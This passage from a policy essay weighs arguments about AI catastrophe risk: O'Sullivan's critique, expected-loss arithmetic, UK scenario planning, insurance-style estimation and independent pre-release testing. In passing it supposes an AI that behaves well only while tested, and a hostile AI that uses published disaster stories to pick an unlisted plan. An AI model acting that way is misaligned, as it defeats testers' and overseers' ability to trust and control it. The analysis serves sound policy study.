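In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, gives a political reason to distrust these scenarios. He points out that the loudest warnings come from people who are building the technology. If a machine could end the world, a company that presents itself as the only responsible builder can ask for enormous investment and little oversight. The promised arrival of superintelligence is usually five to twenty years away, which is soon enough to attract money while putting off accountability.

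O'Sullivan also argues that these stories draw attention away from people AI already harms. Handheld devices direct Amazon's warehouse workers and monitor their toilet breaks. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, suffer psychological trauma from the material they view so that AI can learn to filter it.

A company's financial interest is a good reason to check its warnings about superintelligence, but it doesn't make them false. Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same warning, and they want nobody to build superintelligence, a policy that would ruin these companies' plans. A company's argument becomes self-serving when it adds that the danger is a reason for that company to build superintelligence first.

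The evidence that fear of superintelligence crowds out help with present harms is mixed. O'Sullivan complains that an American executive order on AI put its most forceful obligations on the developers of very large models. But he also says these companies use fear of future systems to avoid regulation, and here the fear led to more of it. He doesn't measure whether warehouse workers would have got more help if officials had never heard of superintelligence. They plausibly would have, because officials have limited time, which is a reason to prefer policies that also reduce present harms.

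### When proof would come too late

The case for giving unproven scenarios substantial weight starts from expected loss, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. With eight billion people alive, the tournament superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and the AI experts' 3% amounts to 240 million. Even a chance of one in 100,000 amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

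A government can't choose a policy from those totals alone, because a policy is worth only the part of the loss it prevents. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If engineers were certain to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be about zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be a terrible mistake. The mission's value depends on the difference between the chance of extinction with it and without it. The same applies to smaller reductions in risk. Suppose a $2 billion programme lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.95%. It prevents $5 billion in losses on average, so it's worth the money.

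The time needed to prepare matters too. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on the website of LawAI, an institute for law and AI, argues that governments will need years to build the expertise to oversee AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so they can't wait until such AI exists to start. The paper assumes that there is a real possibility of such AI within ten years, but doesn't try to prove this.

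Whether waiting is a mistake depends on how early the warning would come. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost an unprepared country 1,000, while preparing costs 2 and would prevent the whole loss. A government that waits pays nothing unless the danger appears, but then it may not have time to prepare. If there is a 90% chance that the warning would come early enough, waiting costs about 1 on average, so it's better than preparing now. If the chance is only 50%, waiting costs about 5, so preparing now is better. METR's estimate in November 2026 surprised even the AI 2027 forecasters, so a government that needs years to prepare shouldn't count on an early warning.

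The standard objection to expected loss is that a tiny, invented probability can dominate every decision if the stakes are large enough. Suppose extinction would prevent ten million billion future lives. Reducing its probability by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, which is more than saving 9,000 people today with certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. The arithmetic also doesn't settle which policy to choose, because somebody else could invent a chance of two in a trillion that the same policy would *cause* extinction, which would reverse the result.

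This is a decisive objection to acting on one chance in a trillion, but not to acting on one in a hundred. It is reasonable to insure a house that will probably never burn down. But nobody can show which of these two probabilities is closer to the risk from AI. A sensible rule is to count a probability only if someone can give reasons for it that don't depend on how terrible the outcome would be. The recent progress in mathematics and AI research is such a reason to expect much more capable AI. There is less evidence that such an AI would have hostile goals and the power to achieve them.

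### Planning without a forecast

The UK Government Office for Science describes five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) and declines to estimate how likely any of them is. This is scenario planning, which looks for policies that work in most of the futures.

The planners began with factors that were both important and very uncertain. They chose six: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, whether it is secure, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it replaces, and how far countries cooperate. An earlier version from 2023, which drew on more than 70 experts, had only five, because it treated jobs as part of adoption. Each of the five had two extremes, which made 2^5, or 32, combinations. The planners removed combinations that didn't make sense together, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The 2026 version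 updates those five:

| Future | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few organisations adopt it, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Many adopt it, and security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Match most people at most cognitive tasks | New jobs appear, and international standards keep most systems secure |
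| Transformation Economy | The same | AI displaces many workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Companies race, and AIs with unintended goals pose severe risks |

None of the five futures includes any action by the British government, so officials can test a policy by adding it to each one and asking what would change and how well the policy would do. Scenario scrutiny, by contrast, requires one detailed story in which the policy succeeds.

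Leaving out likelihoods avoids invented numbers, and it does no harm when a policy works well in every future. But suppose a policy would save many lives in Take-Off and waste a lot of money in Slow Burn. Officials then have to decide which future matters more, and if they don't discuss probabilities, they will probably rely on unstated ones.

There is little evidence that scenario planning improves decisions. It became famous after the oil company Shell responded well to the 1973 oil crisis, and by 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using it. Yet Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on how it affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two measured confidence and reached opposite results.

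Phadnis and his team studied experts who were advising American transport agencies on investments for the next 30 years, such as roads, railways and ports. Each expert worked through one future in the morning and heard about the others in the afternoon. In one workshop, 55% of the experts' judgements changed. In another, 69% changed, but the experts' average confidence stayed at 81%. The experts also came to prefer more flexible investments. There was no control group, so something else might have changed their minds, and the workshops couldn't show whether the new judgements were better.

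After working through a single future, experts tended to favour whatever would be useful in it. People who have read only AI 2027 may do the same.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (2016), a study of four companies, found that participants came to decide more intuitively, which could be good or bad. As recently as 2023, Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso believed they were the first to measure how scenarios affect the quality of decisions in technology development (*The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*).

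Even supporters of scenario planning report that organisations often use it badly. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. Most gave little detail about how they had built the scenarios or used them in their strategy. In 2006, leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios that included commercial spaceflight, which many of them thought unrealistic, and wrote their own around familiar assumptions. The rejected ideas later influenced the centre. A planner who presents Take-Off to sceptical ministers might have a similar experience.

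### Storytellers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that insurance underwriters, whose job is to estimate what a risk could cost, do the same for AI catastrophes that other people have imagined. People who study only past disasters tend to assume that nothing worse can happen, and AI may cause harms nobody has seen before.

An American terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It asked insurers to suppose that at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 a car bomb had scattered radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and to estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues would turn this kind of exercise into a regular procedure:

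1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new figure for the total risk.
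5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

Suppose the underwriters think a disaster would happen once in a thousand years and cost $50 billion, which adds $50 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who studies only past events, and has a 20% chance of thinking of this one anyway, would count $10 million on average and miss the other $40 million. Imagination could add that $40 million, but the analyst is wrong to omit it only if the underwriters' estimate is about right. If their estimate is far too high, the analyst may be closer to the truth.

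Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters kept independent of the people who write the story, because working through a detailed story can inflate people's estimates, as it did in Tetlock's experiments. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story can treat it sceptically and conclude that it would almost never happen. Separation helps only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If the story frightens them too, a regulator could rely on their estimates and ban something harmless, and it would have been better not to write the story.

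The Atlanta exercise is also an incomplete precedent, because insurers only had to estimate how much damage the bomb would do, not how likely it was. Insurers know what buildings and medical care cost. For an AI takeover, they would also have to guess the probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply to them as much as to other forecasters.

Much uncertainty would remain even if the procedure worked well. Nobody can check an estimate for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Writers may keep choosing dramatic or familiar disasters, and some dangers won't occur to anyone. One disaster can also set off another, as when a power failure disrupts financial markets, but the basic model treats them as independent. Publishing the stories might help attackers, and an AI with hostile goals could read them and choose a plan that isn't on the list. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest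 keeping some stories secret, although that would make them harder to learn from. They also warn regulators not to impose the strictest possible rules solely because someone has imagined a scenario in which the world ends.

### Paying for independent testing

Suppose a government is deciding whether to pay independent experts to test the most capable AI models before companies release them. Companies may test too little themselves because, as Kolt (2024) argues, they are under pressure to outpace rivals and are unlikely to bear the full cost of the harm they cause.

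People who give extinction scenarios little weight can still support testing. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Tests can find security holes and unreliable behaviour in today's models. They also reduce uncertainty, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an important goal of policy in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, they ranked voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary measures. They thought it could give defenders more time to prepare for new abilities, though they would put more effort into protecting hospitals, schools and power grids. O'Sullivan goes further and suggests that governments could make developers demonstrate safety before release. His criticism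 also implies that testers should be independent of the companies and look for present harms, such as bias.

Comparing expected losses leads to the same policy. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter recommends first working out what probability would change the decision. Suppose a government would spend $2 billion on testing over ten years, and the testing would have a one-in-twenty chance of preventing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The testing pays for itself if the chance of such a catastrophe in those ten years is at least 0.4%. If it also prevents $1.8 billion of ordinary harm, the threshold falls to 0.04%. If it prevents $2 billion of ordinary harm, it pays for itself even if there is no chance of a catastrophe.

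Testing would also be useful in all five British futures, but to different degrees. In Slow Burn it would mostly catch ordinary faults. In Augmented Growth it would support the international standards that keep systems secure. It would matter more in Transformation Economy, because companies would have taken people out of most tasks, so fewer people would notice mistakes. In Open Frontier testers would have to finish before release, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing would be most valuable in Take-Off but also least reliable there, because a very capable AI might behave well only while people were testing it. Stories like those in *Dark Speculation* could give testers specific dangers to look for, and separate underwriters could estimate how much damage a successful test would prevent.

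All these approaches therefore support paying for independent tests that cover both present harms and possible catastrophes. The AI 2027 team had already agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor on independent audits of companies' safety measures. The government could start building expertise in such testing now without settling whose probabilities are right.

The agreement ends when a model fails a test and the government has to decide whether to block its release. Suppose delaying all the most capable models for a year would cost $500 billion and halve the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe. The delay would be worth its cost only if the chance without it were at least 10%. Lohn cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and concerned people put it at 25%. If they gave similar figures for this catastrophe, both groups would pay for the tests,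 but only the concerned group would accept the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to giving officials lasting power over which models people may use, and fear that governments would keep extending that power as AI improved.
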